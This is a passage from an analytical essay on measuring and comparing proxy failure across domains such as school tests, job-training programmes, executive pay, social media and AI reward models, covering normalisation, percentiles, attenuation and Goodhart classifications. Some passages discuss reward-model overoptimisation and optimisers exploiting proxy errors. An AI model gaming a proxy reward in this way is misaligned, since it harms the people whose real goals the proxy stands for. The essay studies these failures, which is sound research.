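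They aim for what they call "equal say", meaning that theories a person finds equally likely should have equal influence over her decisions. To measure influence, they treat a theory's scores for $n$ options as the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. Theories that score every option equally have no influence, and they all lie on one line. A theory's influence is its distance from that line. For example, if a theory scores two options −4 and 1, the nearest point on the line is (−1.5, −1.5), because the average score is −1.5. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so equal influence means equal variance.

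The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. The same argument leads to range normalisation if distance is the largest difference on any single option, and to a scale based on the average distance from the median if distance is the sum of the absolute differences. MacAskill and colleagues grant that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct. They also rely on an argument from voting, which holds that a small increase in credence should improve the expected outcome by the same amount for every theory, judged by that theory's own standards. This too leads to equal variance. The voting argument supports a different scale if we count only how often a theory changes the decision, and not how much the outcome improves by that theory's standards.

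Others are less convinced. A collaborator on the project wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method had, "in a certain sense", failed. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that equalising variance can recommend a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person finds at all plausible.

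The method may give each theory equal say without showing how much is really at stake. Similarly, giving two committee members one vote each is fair, but it doesn't show that they care equally about the outcome. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three possible purposes for a common scale: describing how the theories' values actually compare, deliberately departing from the true comparison (for example, to stop a theory with enormous stakes from deciding everything), and allowing a fair compromise where no true comparison exists. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on the first purpose.

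Equalising variance could suit a regulator who has to combine reports from several industries and doesn't want one industry's measure to dominate. MacAskill and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a government could use it to weigh a programme's benefits for people against its harm to the environment. But someone who asks whether a recommender system failed worse than a school test wants to compare the sizes of the losses. Dividing each loss by its baseline SD treats one SD as equally important in both domains, which assumes part of the answer.

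They also warn against rescaling separately for each decision. If a theory's scores have the same spread in every decision, no decision can have higher stakes than another. They prove that any such method can recommend A over B, B over C and then C over A. They prefer to fix the scale once, over all the decisions a person might face. For a proxy, the counterpart is dividing by the spread across everyone the measure is meant to cover, instead of the spread within one study's sample. That would prevent range restriction within a domain, but it would not make the SDs of two domains equivalent.

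### Percentile comparisons

Another weakness of SDs is that they assume a scale's steps are equal. Percentile methods avoid this assumption. Ho (2009), in *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests*, develops statistics that stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of scores. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, use one of these statistics to compare state tests with NAEP.

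Most reports at the time used the percentage of students who pass a proficiency mark. Whether this figure shows progress, stagnation or decline can depend on where officials put the mark. In one simulated example, the average score rises and the spread narrows a little. The share of students above the mark rises from 63% to 84% if the mark is 500, stays at 26% if it is 700, and falls from 5% to 2% if it is 800.

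The percentile method uses the whole distribution. For every possible mark, it plots the share of students at or below the mark in the earlier year against the share in the later year. The area under the resulting curve is the probability $P$ that a randomly chosen later score is higher than a randomly chosen earlier one. In the simulated example, $P$ is 61%. A formula then converts this into something like an effect size:

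$$V = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of SDs on a normal distribution. $V$ is the distance, in SDs, between two equally wide normal distributions that overlap to the same degree. It is 0 when $P$ is 50% and 0.40 in the example.

States usually published only the shares of students above three or four cutoff scores, so Thiessen and colleagues estimated the rest of each score distribution. They obtained 215 usable pairs of trends from 32 states. Between 2003 and 2005, the average $V$ was 0.118 on state tests and 0.034 on NAEP, a gap of 0.084. Between 2005 and 2007, the gap was 0.040. The larger gains on state tests therefore don't depend on assuming that either test's scale has equal steps.

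In practice, $V$ was close to the ordinary effect size. On NAEP, the two averaged 0.0489 and 0.0479. For the 15 state trends where both were available, their correlation was 0.73, or 0.97 without one odd result from Delaware that may have been a reporting error.

The method also avoids Stevens's objection in the satisfaction survey. The survey's average could rise or fall depending on how someone numbered the answers. But each person's later answer was above half of the earlier ones and below the other half, so $P$ is 50% and $V$ is 0 under any numbering that keeps the order.

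Percentiles can also put more of the five cases into the same form. For political tweets on Twitter, the shares of wanted and unwanted tweets in the two feeds give a $P$ of about 47%, counting ties as half, and a $V$ of about −0.10. Win rates in language-model research are closely related, but they compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two random draws.

A drawback of percentiles is that they discard the distance between scores. Once every later score is below every earlier one, $P$ is 0 and $V$ has no finite value, however much further the scores fall. If two new traffic systems both made every journey slower than the slowest one under the old system, a percentile comparison would give both the same result, even if one caused delays of ten minutes and the other delays of ten hours. This matters when the size of a difference is meaningful, as it is for minutes and dollars.

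Percentiles don't solve the problem of baseline variance either. If the gym's customers had an SD of 5 instead of 10, the same 10-point fall would give a $P$ of 8% instead of 24%, and a $V$ of −2 instead of −1.

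## When the reference objective is itself a proxy

Measures of proxy failure in two domains can use the same unit and divisor even when one domain's reference objective is better than the other's. Audit tests, share prices and survey answers are themselves proxies, because they stand in for goals that nobody observes directly. Research on job training in the United States shows how much a conclusion about a proxy can depend on the reference objective.

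### Job training: levels and gains

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) created the main federal training programme for disadvantaged Americans in the 1980s and 1990s, and about 620 local agencies ran it. According to *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004), the statute defined good performance for adults as the increases in employment and earnings, and the reductions in welfare dependency, that resulted from taking part.

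In practice, the government rewarded agencies if many participants had jobs when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and if those with jobs earned good wages. The Department of Labor wrongly believed that almost all participants were unemployed when they joined, which would have made these figures equivalent to before-and-after changes. Heckman and colleagues report that a successful agency could receive up to 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget.

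These measures describe the level of a participant's earnings, while the statute concerns the gain, which is her earnings minus what she would have earned without the programme. Suppose one applicant would earn \$1,500 a month with the programme and \$1,450 without it, and another would earn \$800 with it and \$500 without it. An agency should take the first applicant if it wants high levels and the second if it wants large gains.

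Comparing earnings before and after the programme doesn't measure the gain either. Barnow and Smith point out that participants' earnings typically fall shortly before they join. If a woman who usually earns \$1,000 a month joins after her earnings fall to \$400 and later earns \$1,050, the before-and-after change is \$650. If her earnings would have returned to \$1,000 without the programme, the gain is \$50.

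Heckman and colleagues also note that people's later earnings seem to vary mostly because of what they would have earned without the programme, and much less because of differences in how much they gained from it. This limits how well any measure of earnings levels can track gains. Suppose the standard deviation of the gain is a tenth of that of no-programme earnings, and the two are unrelated. Even a perfect measure of later earnings would then have a correlation of only about 0.10 with the gain. A proxy could therefore be almost perfect when the reference is later earnings but almost useless when it is the gain.

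### The trial

In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used a randomised trial at 16 agencies to test the rewarded measures against gains. A lottery gave some accepted applicants access to the programme and excluded the rest for 18 months. The researchers had tried to choose sites at random, but too many refused, so they used agencies that volunteered.

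A trial can estimate the average gain for a group but not the gain for any one person, because each person is either in the programme or out of it. The researchers therefore compared groups:

1. They sorted adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as race, education, welfare receipt and time since their last job.
2. For each subgroup, they subtracted the control group's average earnings from the treatment group's. They divided the result by the share who enrolled, since 41% of the men and 37% of the women offered a place never took part.
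3. They averaged each rewarded measure over the subgroup.
4. They used a regression to check whether subgroups with better scores on the measure had larger gains.

The table shows the regression coefficients for earnings gains in dollars, with standard errors in brackets. For wages and weekly earnings, each coefficient is the difference in the gain for one extra dollar. For employment, it is the difference in the gain between a subgroup in which everyone has a job and one in which nobody does.

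| Rewarded measure | Women, gain over 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving | −578 (304) | −1,730 (1,281) | +465 (395) | −1,406 (1,653) |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later | −4 (9) | −12 (37) | +7 (7) | −21 (32) |
| Employed on leaving | −118 (942) | −2,066 (3,929) | +2,543 (1,385) | +3,674 (5,869) |
| Employed 13 weeks later | +1,513 (1,482) | −1,873 (6,237) | +2,579 (2,487) | +18,716 (9,842) |

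Heckman and colleagues ran the same regressions for gains in employment. Across both sets, 20 of the 32 coefficients are negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. The most variation in gains that any measure explained was about 12%, for women's hourly wages against their gain in employment over 18 months, and that coefficient had the wrong sign. The rewarded measure that did best was men's employment 13 weeks after leaving, which has a positive coefficient in all four regressions.

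The paper concludes that the rewarded measures have "essentially a zero correlation" with long-run gains. The evidence that the measures were perverse is weaker, because only one of the 32 coefficients is statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

They also estimated how gains vary with earnings, assuming that people would keep the same rank in the earnings distribution with or without the programme. The lowest-earning fifth of women had no earnings in either case. From there up to the 90th percentile, women gained about \$800 over 18 months whatever their rank, although those near the top of this range earned far more than those near the bottom. An agency that used a good predictor of earnings to choose between women in this range would have raised its measured performance but left the average gain about the same.

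### More than one goal

A measure can also be a good proxy for one goal in the statute but not for another. Barnow and Smith review seven studies of such measures, and only one clearly supports the measures that were rewarded. It covered a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Early employment and earnings tracked participants' earnings gains, but early employment tracked savings in welfare payments only after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and local job markets. In a study of welfare-to-work programmes in five places, early employment correlated with earnings gains in most programmes but not with welfare savings.

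Adjusting scores for who takes part doesn't always help. Schochet (2014), in *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?*, studied Job Corps, a federal training programme for young people. The adjustment changed the centres' scores, but the adjusted scores still did not correlate with the estimated gains.

Researchers can miss damage even with a reference that measures exactly the right thing if they use it only after the rewards begin. Heckman and colleagues give an invented example with two groups of trainees and two services.

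| | Classroom training | Help with job search |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Gain 100, measured score 20 | Gain 40, measured score 40 |
| Group B | Gain 30, measured score 10 | Gain 40, measured score 40 |

Without rewards, staff who want the largest gains send group A to the classroom and help group B search for jobs, for a total gain of 140. Once the measured score brings in money, they give both groups job-search help, and the total falls to 80. Researchers who arrive later find identical gains and identical scores in the two groups, so they can't detect the loss of 60 from their data.

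The same regressions can miss a benefit. If the rewards made staff work harder and raised everyone's gain by \$100, the gains of high-scoring and low-scoring subgroups would rise equally and the coefficients wouldn't change.

### Random error in the reference

The correlations in the job-training study are low partly because the estimated gains are noisy. Across seven groups of women, divided by how recently they had worked, the estimated 18-month gains ranged from \$171 to \$1,874. The standard deviation of these seven estimates is about \$620, but their typical standard error is about \$900. Random error alone would usually produce more variation than that, so the real gains may hardly differ between the groups.

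Random error weakens a correlation by a predictable amount, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If the errors in the proxy and the reference are unrelated to each other and to everything else, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_P\, r_R}$$

where $r_P$ and $r_R$ are the reliabilities of the proxy and the reference. To correct for random error, divide the observed correlation by the square root. This can reverse a ranking. In the example below, the proxies have no random error.

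| | Observed correlation | Reliability of reference | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Domain B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Domain B's proxy looks worse only because its reference is noisier. States' noisy NAEP trends create the same problem.

The correction requires a good estimate of reliability. Researchers can get one by measuring the same thing twice, for instance by asking users the same question a week apart, or by splitting a long test into halves and comparing the scores. If domain B's reliability could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.49, its corrected correlation could be anywhere between 0.57 and 0.80. When reliability is close to zero, as it is for the seven groups of women, the correction is useless because it divides by a number close to zero.

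The coefficients in the job-training study are a better guide than the correlations. Random error in the gains shrinks a correlation towards zero on average, but it makes a regression coefficient less precise without biasing it towards zero. So attenuation doesn't explain the many negative coefficients for women, though most are too imprecise to show much individually.

### Error that the reference shares with the proxy

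Random error in the reference makes a proxy look worse than it is, while errors that the proxy and the reference share make it look better.

Let $G$ be the goal and $S$ an error that affects both measures, such as a liking for confident answers that two reward models have in common. Each measure also has some random error of its own:

$$P = G + S + e_P \qquad R = G + S + e_R$$

Suppose $G$ and $S$ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, and both random errors have a variance of 0.25. The proxy and the reference then correlate at 2/2.25 = 0.89. Each also has a reliability of 0.89, because $S$ is the same across repeated measurements and so counts as signal. Correcting for attenuation raises the correlation to 1.0, which is even further from the proxy's correlation with the goal, which is only 0.67, or 0.71 without the proxy's random error.

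If developers then optimise the proxy and the whole increase comes from $S$, the reference rises as much as the proxy, so the gap between them is zero even though the goal hasn't changed.

A proxy reward model trained on a gold model's labels can learn the gold model's mistakes, and the gold score can't be used to detect them. In executive pay, the shared error can come from misleading accounts, and on social media it can come from a survey question that the platform chose to match its own measures.

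The job-training trial also has a shared error. Only people in the treatment group had a leaving date, so the rewarded measures describe some of the same people whose earnings are used to estimate the gain. If a subgroup's treatment group happened to include unusually employable people, its score and its estimated gain would both be too high. This would raise the correlation, so it can't explain the negative results.

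Shared error is a serious problem for comparisons between domains because a better reference can make a domain look worse. Suppose that in each of two domains the proxy rises by 1 SD and the goal by 0.2 SD. One domain has an independent reference, which rises by 0.2 SD, so the gap between proxy and reference is 0.8 SD. In the other, the reference picks up half of the proxy's false improvement and rises by 0.6 SD, so the gap is 0.4 SD. The measured failure is twice as large in the domain with the better reference, even though the actual failures are identical.

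### How far the true correlation can be from the observed one

Even if nobody knows how much error the proxy and the reference share, the proxy's correlation with the goal must fall within limits that depend on its correlation with the reference, $\rho$, and on the reference's validity, $v$. The reference's validity is its own correlation with the goal.

To derive the limits, put all three on a standard scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then divide the proxy and the goal each into a part that the reference predicts and a part that it doesn't:

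$$P = \rho R + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,A \qquad G = vR + \sqrt{1-v^2}\,B$$

The leftover parts $A$ and $B$ also have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with $R$. Multiplying the two expressions and taking the average gives

$$\text{corr}(P,G) = \rho v + \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-v^2)}\;\text{corr}(A,B)$$

The data on $P$ and $R$ say nothing about the correlation between $A$ and $B$, but it can't be below −1 or above 1. The correlation between the proxy and the goal is therefore within

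$$\rho v \pm \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-v^2)}$$

Suppose the proxy and the reference correlate at 0.9 in one domain, and the reference's validity (its correlation with the true objective) is also 0.9. The proxy's correlation with the true objective is then the product, 0.81, plus or minus at most the square-root term, 0.19, so it lies between 0.62 and 1.00. In another domain, the observed correlation is 0.6 and the validity is 0.7. The product is 0.42 and the square-root term is 0.57, which gives a range from −0.15 to 0.99.

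The first proxy has a much higher observed correlation than the second, 0.9 against 0.6, but this doesn't establish that its true correlation is higher. The true correlations could be 0.65 for the first and 0.95 for the second. The second proxy's true correlation could also be slightly negative.

These limits cover both kinds of error. If all the error in the reference is random, the true correlation is $\rho/v$, which is 1.00 in the first domain and 0.86 in the second. Error that the reference shares with the proxy makes the true correlation lower than $\rho/v$, at worst at the bottom of the range. If $\rho$ is larger than $v$, $\rho/v$ is above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so at least some of the agreement between the proxy and the reference must come from shared error.

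A ranking is guaranteed only if the references have extremely high validity. The next table gives the range for each observed correlation when the two domains' references are equally valid.

| Validity of both references | True correlation if 0.9 observed | True correlation if 0.6 observed | Order certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.83 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.71 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.32 to 0.82 | No |
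| 0.90 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.19 to 0.89 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.32 to 0.94 | −0.15 to 0.99 | No |

The same table applies to a single domain before and after optimisation. If the observed correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the reference's validity stays at 0.90, the true correlation could have fallen by as much as 0.81 or risen by as much as 0.27. A rise would require an odd pattern of errors, but we can't rule it out from the two observed correlations alone.

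These limits apply only to correlations. For a standardised gap, one would need to know both the reference's validity at the baseline and how far behaviour has moved from the baseline, as in the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved. The distance matters because optimisation can later increase an error that the reference shares with the proxy.

### Grading the references in the five cases

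The five cases have references of very different quality. The table lists them roughly from best to worst.

| Reference | Random error | Error shared with the proxy | What is known about validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward written by the experimenter | None if calculated exactly | None | Exactly 1, because the reward is the goal |
| NAEP, for state tests | Small for national averages, large for one state's trend | Some, if both tests leave out the same skills | Unmeasured, but the test covers a wide range of material |
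| Gold reward model | Almost none, since it gives the same response the same score | Probably large | Unmeasured at the pressures where it matters |
| Shareholder return | Large for a single year | Large if investors believe misleading accounts | Unmeasured |
| Survey answer | Large for a single answer | Probably small, unless the platform picks the question | Unclear, because different questions give different verdicts |

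The experimenter's reward is the only perfect reference, and it is perfect only because the goal is artificial. Nobody outside the simulation cares whether an agent crosses a grid, so a failure can be measured exactly and still be unimportant.

Placing NAEP second is fairly safe because researchers can estimate most of its errors, and its designers don't answer to the schools whose state tests it checks.

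The order of the other three depends on which fault matters most. Surveys are last because the same users' answers can favour a feed on one question and count against it on another, as in the Twitter audit, and no one can say which answer is closer to the goal. But someone who worries mainly about shared error could reasonably put surveys above both gold models and share prices, because a user who clicks on a post and then says she didn't want to see it has given evidence that clicks can't provide. Gold models, by contrast, give very consistent scores that may be wrong in the same way each time.

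A randomised trial like the one in job training would rank near the top as a reference for average gains, because random assignment makes the treatment and control groups alike except by chance. For small subgroups, it is about as noisy as anything in the table. The quality of a reference therefore depends on the comparison a researcher wants to make.

### Meaningless or only imprecise?

A sceptic could argue that references this unequal make comparisons between domains meaningless. Suppes and Zinnes's test, which rules out statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale, could also apply to the choice of reference. If one of two equally defensible references makes domain A look worse and the other makes domain B look worse, then "A's proxy failed worse" is neither true nor false until somebody picks a reference. In job training, the rewarded measures could look excellent against later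 earnings and worthless against earnings gains, and in some programmes they tracked earnings gains but not welfare savings. On this view, a ranking of domains mostly reflects which references researchers happened to have.

The reply is that a comparison can be meaningful even when the instruments are poor. If one city's thermometer is accurate to within 1 degree and another's to within 10, it still makes sense to ask which city is warmer, though the readings may be too imprecise to tell. Likewise, if each domain has a definite goal, each proxy has a definite correlation with its goal. With an imperfect reference, we can only place that correlation within a range, so we can rank two domains if their ranges don't overlap.

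The reply is right when the goal is one definite quantity. What a trainee would have earned without the programme is hard to estimate, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Since the statutory goal was earnings gains, the level of later earnings is then a less valid measure of that goal, and so a less defensible reference than gains.

The sceptic is right when people haven't settled what the goal is. The JTPA statute asked agencies to serve those who could benefit from training and those most in need of it, and Heckman and colleagues point out that these can be different people. Better measurement won't show which group a good proxy should favour. Social media has the same problem because platforms, users and the public want different things from a feed. Validity is undefined in these cases because there is no single goal for the reference to correlate with. A comparison becomes possible once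 someone names a goal for each domain, but the result holds only for those goals.

Even where the reply is correct, it often helps little in practice, because researchers rarely know how valid a reference is. To measure its validity they would need to observe the goal, and then they wouldn't need the reference. If they know only that the reference isn't negatively correlated with the goal, an observed correlation of 0.9 between proxy and reference is compatible with a true correlation between proxy and goal anywhere from −0.44 to 1. An observed 0.6 is compatible with anything from −0.80 to 1. These bounds can be stated, but they overlap too much to rank the proxies.

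Researchers can still calculate how good the references would have to be for a ranking to hold. If both have the same validity, the observed order of two correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ is certain to be the true order only when that validity is above

$$v^* = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho_1\rho_2+\sqrt{(1-\rho_1^2)(1-\rho_2^2)}}{2}}$$

For correlations of 0.9 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.97. For 0.9 and 0, it is 0.85, so a large enough difference can still be informative when the reference is mediocre. Among firms that adopted EVA bonuses, the average correlation fell from 0.295 to 0.070. If we treat these averages as a single firm's correlations, the threshold is 0.993. A yearly stock return is very unlikely to track an executive's contribution that closely. In the Courty–Marschke test, a fall of that size can therefore count as evidence about firm value only if we also assume that the errors in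 shareholder return did not change along with executives' behaviour.

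## Whether a shared mechanism or shared anchors could supply a common scale

Even with perfect references, the five cases would lack a common unit. A unit might come from a cause that all the failures share, from the angle between proxy and goal, or from an anchor, meaning something researchers can measure in both domains. Researchers could also do without a unit and sort failures into classes.

### One mechanism in many fields

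In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid residents for every dead rat they delivered, and later for every tail. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but live rats without tails appeared around the city, and some residents bred rats for the reward. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that failures like this one have the same mechanism in every field. A regulator, here the colonial government, has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. If some ways of raising the proxy do little for the goal, the reward pushes agents towards them, and the proxy becomes a worse guide to the goal.

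The agents don't need intentions. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and one biologist saw 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. The fastest newborns win, and speed is a rough sign of health, but a weak newborn can win by growing strong forearms at the expense of the rest of its body. The paper's other examples include school tests, company performance measures, social media and AI.

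John and colleagues name two conditions for this pressure. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough to offer many ways to improve the proxy without advancing the goal. Other forces can counteract the pressure. For example, a company whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, so its managers have reason to correct them. Proxies in two domains under the same pressure can therefore diverge from their goals by different amounts.

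A common cause doesn't by itself provide a common unit. Heat expands both the mercury in a thermometer and the steel in a bridge, but a millimetre of expansion represents a different amount of heating in each. Physicists can convert between the two because they know how much each material expands per degree. Comparing proxy failures this way would require a theory of what the common quantity is and how far each kind of system diverges per unit of it. John and colleagues don't claim to have such a theory. They describe existing formal models as "highly domain specific" and say it is unclear how these models relate to one another, or what a formal model of the shared mechanism would look like.

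Language-model research suggests that a common scale would be hard to build. Gao and colleagues optimised the same kind of reward model in two ways, but the same KL divergence did not represent the same amount of optimisation in both.

### What the commentators disputed

The journal published the paper with 20 commentaries, and several commentators questioned who decides what the goal is. Nonacs, for example, considered peahens that choose mates with showy tails. Such a tail may be a poor indicator of a male's health, but a peahen's sons will inherit it and attract mates. If her goal is to have successful offspring, the tail hasn't failed as a proxy.

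John and colleagues reply that proxy failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agent one has in mind, and that no single choice is correct. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it means the mechanism alone can't supply a unit. The size of a divergence depends on the goal, which the mechanism doesn't determine. In the job-training study, for example, the size depended on whether the goal was earnings levels or earnings gains.

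Other commentators gave examples of proxies that were poor from the start. In response, John and colleagues distinguished "closed" failure, in which optimisation makes the proxy worse, from "open" failure, in which the proxy is inadequate for other reasons. Their original theory covered only closed failure. If the EVA bonuses caused the fall in correlation that Sloof and van Praag measured, that failure was closed. Much of the failure in job training was probably open, because earnings levels would have been a poor guide to earnings gains even if the government had never based rewards on those levels.

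The distinction matters because relying more heavily on the proxy may help with an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. A single low correlation between proxy and reference can't show which kind of failure has occurred.

*Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) describes another way a proxy can deteriorate. Psychologists are supposed to support a test with several kinds of evidence, including a theory of what it measures. In practice, many skip the theory and rely on the statistical properties of the scores, which are easier to report. Higgins and colleagues call this "proxy pruning" and argue that it makes a measure easier to read but less faithful. Indices of proxy failure could have the same problem, since a field's index may be simple partly because its researchers left out the parts of the goal that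 were hardest to measure.

### The angle depends on how someone counts actions

Baker's angle and the projected angle look more promising because neither changes with the units of the proxy or the goal, but both depend on how someone describes the available actions.

When the manager who can cut waste or develop products counts her effort in hours, its effects are $f = (1, 1)$ on firm value and $g = (1, 0)$ on earnings. The angle between $f$ and $g$ is 45 degrees, and its cosine is 0.71. If the company instead records product development in three-hour blocks, each block adds 3 to firm value, so $f$ becomes $(1, 3)$. The cosine falls to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, and the angle grows to 72 degrees, although the manager's work and its effects do not change.

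The firm's share of the possible surplus, which is the squared cosine in the simple model, appears to fall from 50% to 10%. The firm's surplus can't really depend on its timesheets. The error comes from assuming that a unit of either kind of effort costs the manager the same. If effort $a_i$ on task $i$ costs her $\tfrac12 c_i a_i^2$, the cosine should be

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i f_i g_i / c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i f_i^2/c_i}\;\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2/c_i}}$$

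When she counts both tasks in hours, both costs are 1. If she counts the second task in three-hour blocks instead, $c_2$ is 9, because the cost grows with the square of effort. The first square root is then $\sqrt{1 + 9/9} = \sqrt{2}$ and the second is 1. The cosine is again 0.71, so knowing the cost of effort is enough to determine the scaling.

In reinforcement learning, the problem comes from how the experimenter divides up the environment. Suppose an agent can press one of three buttons. The proxy reward is 1 for the first button only, and the true reward is 1 for either of the first two. Subtracting each reward's average, which no policy can affect, leaves a cosine of 0.5 between the two rewards and a projected angle of 60 degrees. If the experimenter replaces the third button with ten identical copies, the agent gains no meaningfully different options, but the cosine rises to 0.67 and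 the angle shrinks to 48 degrees.

Laidlaw and colleagues weight each action by how often a base policy takes it, which solves this problem. If the ten copies together get the same share of presses as the original button, the correlation doesn't change. But the scale then depends on the base policy.

A bonus and a feed could be compared by their angles only if the two scalings meant the same thing. The manager's scaling comes from how tiring or unpleasant she finds each task. A platform can change the weights in its ranking formula with almost no effort, so its scaling would have to come from somewhere else, such as how often the feed shows each kind of post. In the manager's case, the squared cosine is a share of the best attainable result. Even if the scalings were settled, someone would still have to decide whether equal shares are equally important in both domains.

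### Benign, weak and strong failure

A classification avoids the need for a unit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an error:

$$M = G + \xi$$

They imagine a large pool of candidates, such as research papers or versions of a program, and keep only the top few by $M$. As the selection gets stricter, they check whether $M$ and $G$ still correlate among the remaining candidates. They call the failure weak if the correlation goes to zero, because further selection is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, because further selection does harm.

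The result depends largely on how quickly extreme values become rare in the tails of the goal and error distributions. They become rare very fast under a normal distribution, but under a power law the probability of an error of size $x$ falls only in proportion to $x^{-\beta}$ for some constant $\beta$, so huge errors still occur occasionally. An extremely high score probably comes from whichever has the heavier tail, the goal or the error.

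To see how the correlation can become negative, suppose only candidates with a score of at least $m$ survive. A candidate whose goal value is $g$ then needs an error of at least $m - g$. If the error follows a power law and $m$ is high enough, this candidate's average score is

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

The second term is the average overshoot, which is larger for candidates with a lower $g$. With $\beta = 4$ and a cutoff of 10, surviving candidates with a goal value of 0 score 15 on average, higher than the 14.5 for those with a goal value of 1. With an exponential error, the average overshoot is the same whatever error a candidate needed to reach the cutoff, so the correlation is zero. With a normal error, the overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, and the correlation stays positive but weakens.

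Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the model but allow the error to depend on the goal. They also base their classes mainly on what happens to the average goal value:

- **No Goodhart:** it approaches its maximum, and the proxy still correlates with the goal.
- **Benign:** it approaches its maximum, although the correlation goes to zero.
- **Weak:** it stays below some level short of its maximum.
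- **Strong:** it approaches its minimum.

The two papers therefore give some cases different labels.

| Goal and error | Average goal as selection tightens | 2024 definition | 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal and independent | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Goal spread evenly from 0 to 1, independent exponential error | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Goal spread evenly from 0 to 1, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 | Strong | Weak |
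| Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is small | Falls to 0 | Strong | Strong |

In the third row, extreme selection is no better than choosing at random. A reader could reasonably call that harmful, since moderate selection does better, or merely useless, since the average is no lower than before selection.

Knowing how heavy the tails are isn't always enough to predict how selection affects the goal. If the goal and the error are both normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and the proxy is their sum, the average goal changes by about $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$ for each point added to a high cutoff on the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal has the larger variance, which keeps this ratio positive. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the ratio is −0.25, so raising the cutoff lowers the average goal without limit even though neither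 tail is heavy.

### What a class leaves out

The classes pass the invariance test. Selection uses only the order of the proxy scores, and a correlation doesn't depend on units, so changing the unit or zero point of either score doesn't change the class. But a change that preserves only the order of the goal values may change it. Suppose half of the selected candidates always have a goal value of 0, and the other half have a value that grows without limit as selection gets stricter. The average also grows without limit, so by the 2025 definitions the failure is at worst benign. Replacing each value $G$ with $G/(1+G)$ keeps every candidate's rank, but the average now approaches 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1, so the failure becomes weak. Classifying failures therefore requires a goal scale on which differences between values are meaningful.

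Classifying a failure as strong or benign also doesn't measure its size. If one domain's failure is strong and another's is benign, we can rank them by what would happen under unlimited pressure. But we can't rank two strong failures this way, or by which has the heavier tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the average goal falls roughly in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $m$ is the cutoff and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Doubling the cutoff reduces the goal to a quarter of its value when $b$ is 3 and to a sixteenth when $b$ is 5, so the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter.

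Real systems operate under limited pressure, which may be too low to show which class of failure applies. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the goal and the error both follow power laws, but the goal has a lighter tail. The strong effect appears only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million, so someone who tested a million candidates would see a proxy that worked well. With a log-normal error, which has a moderately heavy tail, their calculations show the average goal rising, falling and then rising again to a new high. Data that ended in the dip would wrongly suggest a strong failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have not proved that the second rise occurs, and they warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

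Audits have the same limitation. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 has an enormous error. A researcher who carefully checks 1,000 random candidates has a 99% chance of finding none of them. An optimiser that searches ten million candidates will find about 100 and rank them at the top.

Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in most real settings, the error is as hard to observe as the goal. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude that nobody can tell in advance which class a general-purpose AI system falls into, because nobody can write down human preferences as a formula and so the tail of the error is unknown. That conclusion is well supported, but they also treat strong failure as a plausible default, and an unknown tail is not evidence of a heavy one. They argue that the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained, which is plausible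 but gives no estimate of how heavy the tail is.

### How educators link tests

Education researchers compare scores on different tests by using something the tests have in common. In the simplest method, the same students take both tests, and researchers treat two scores as equivalent if the same share of students falls below each.

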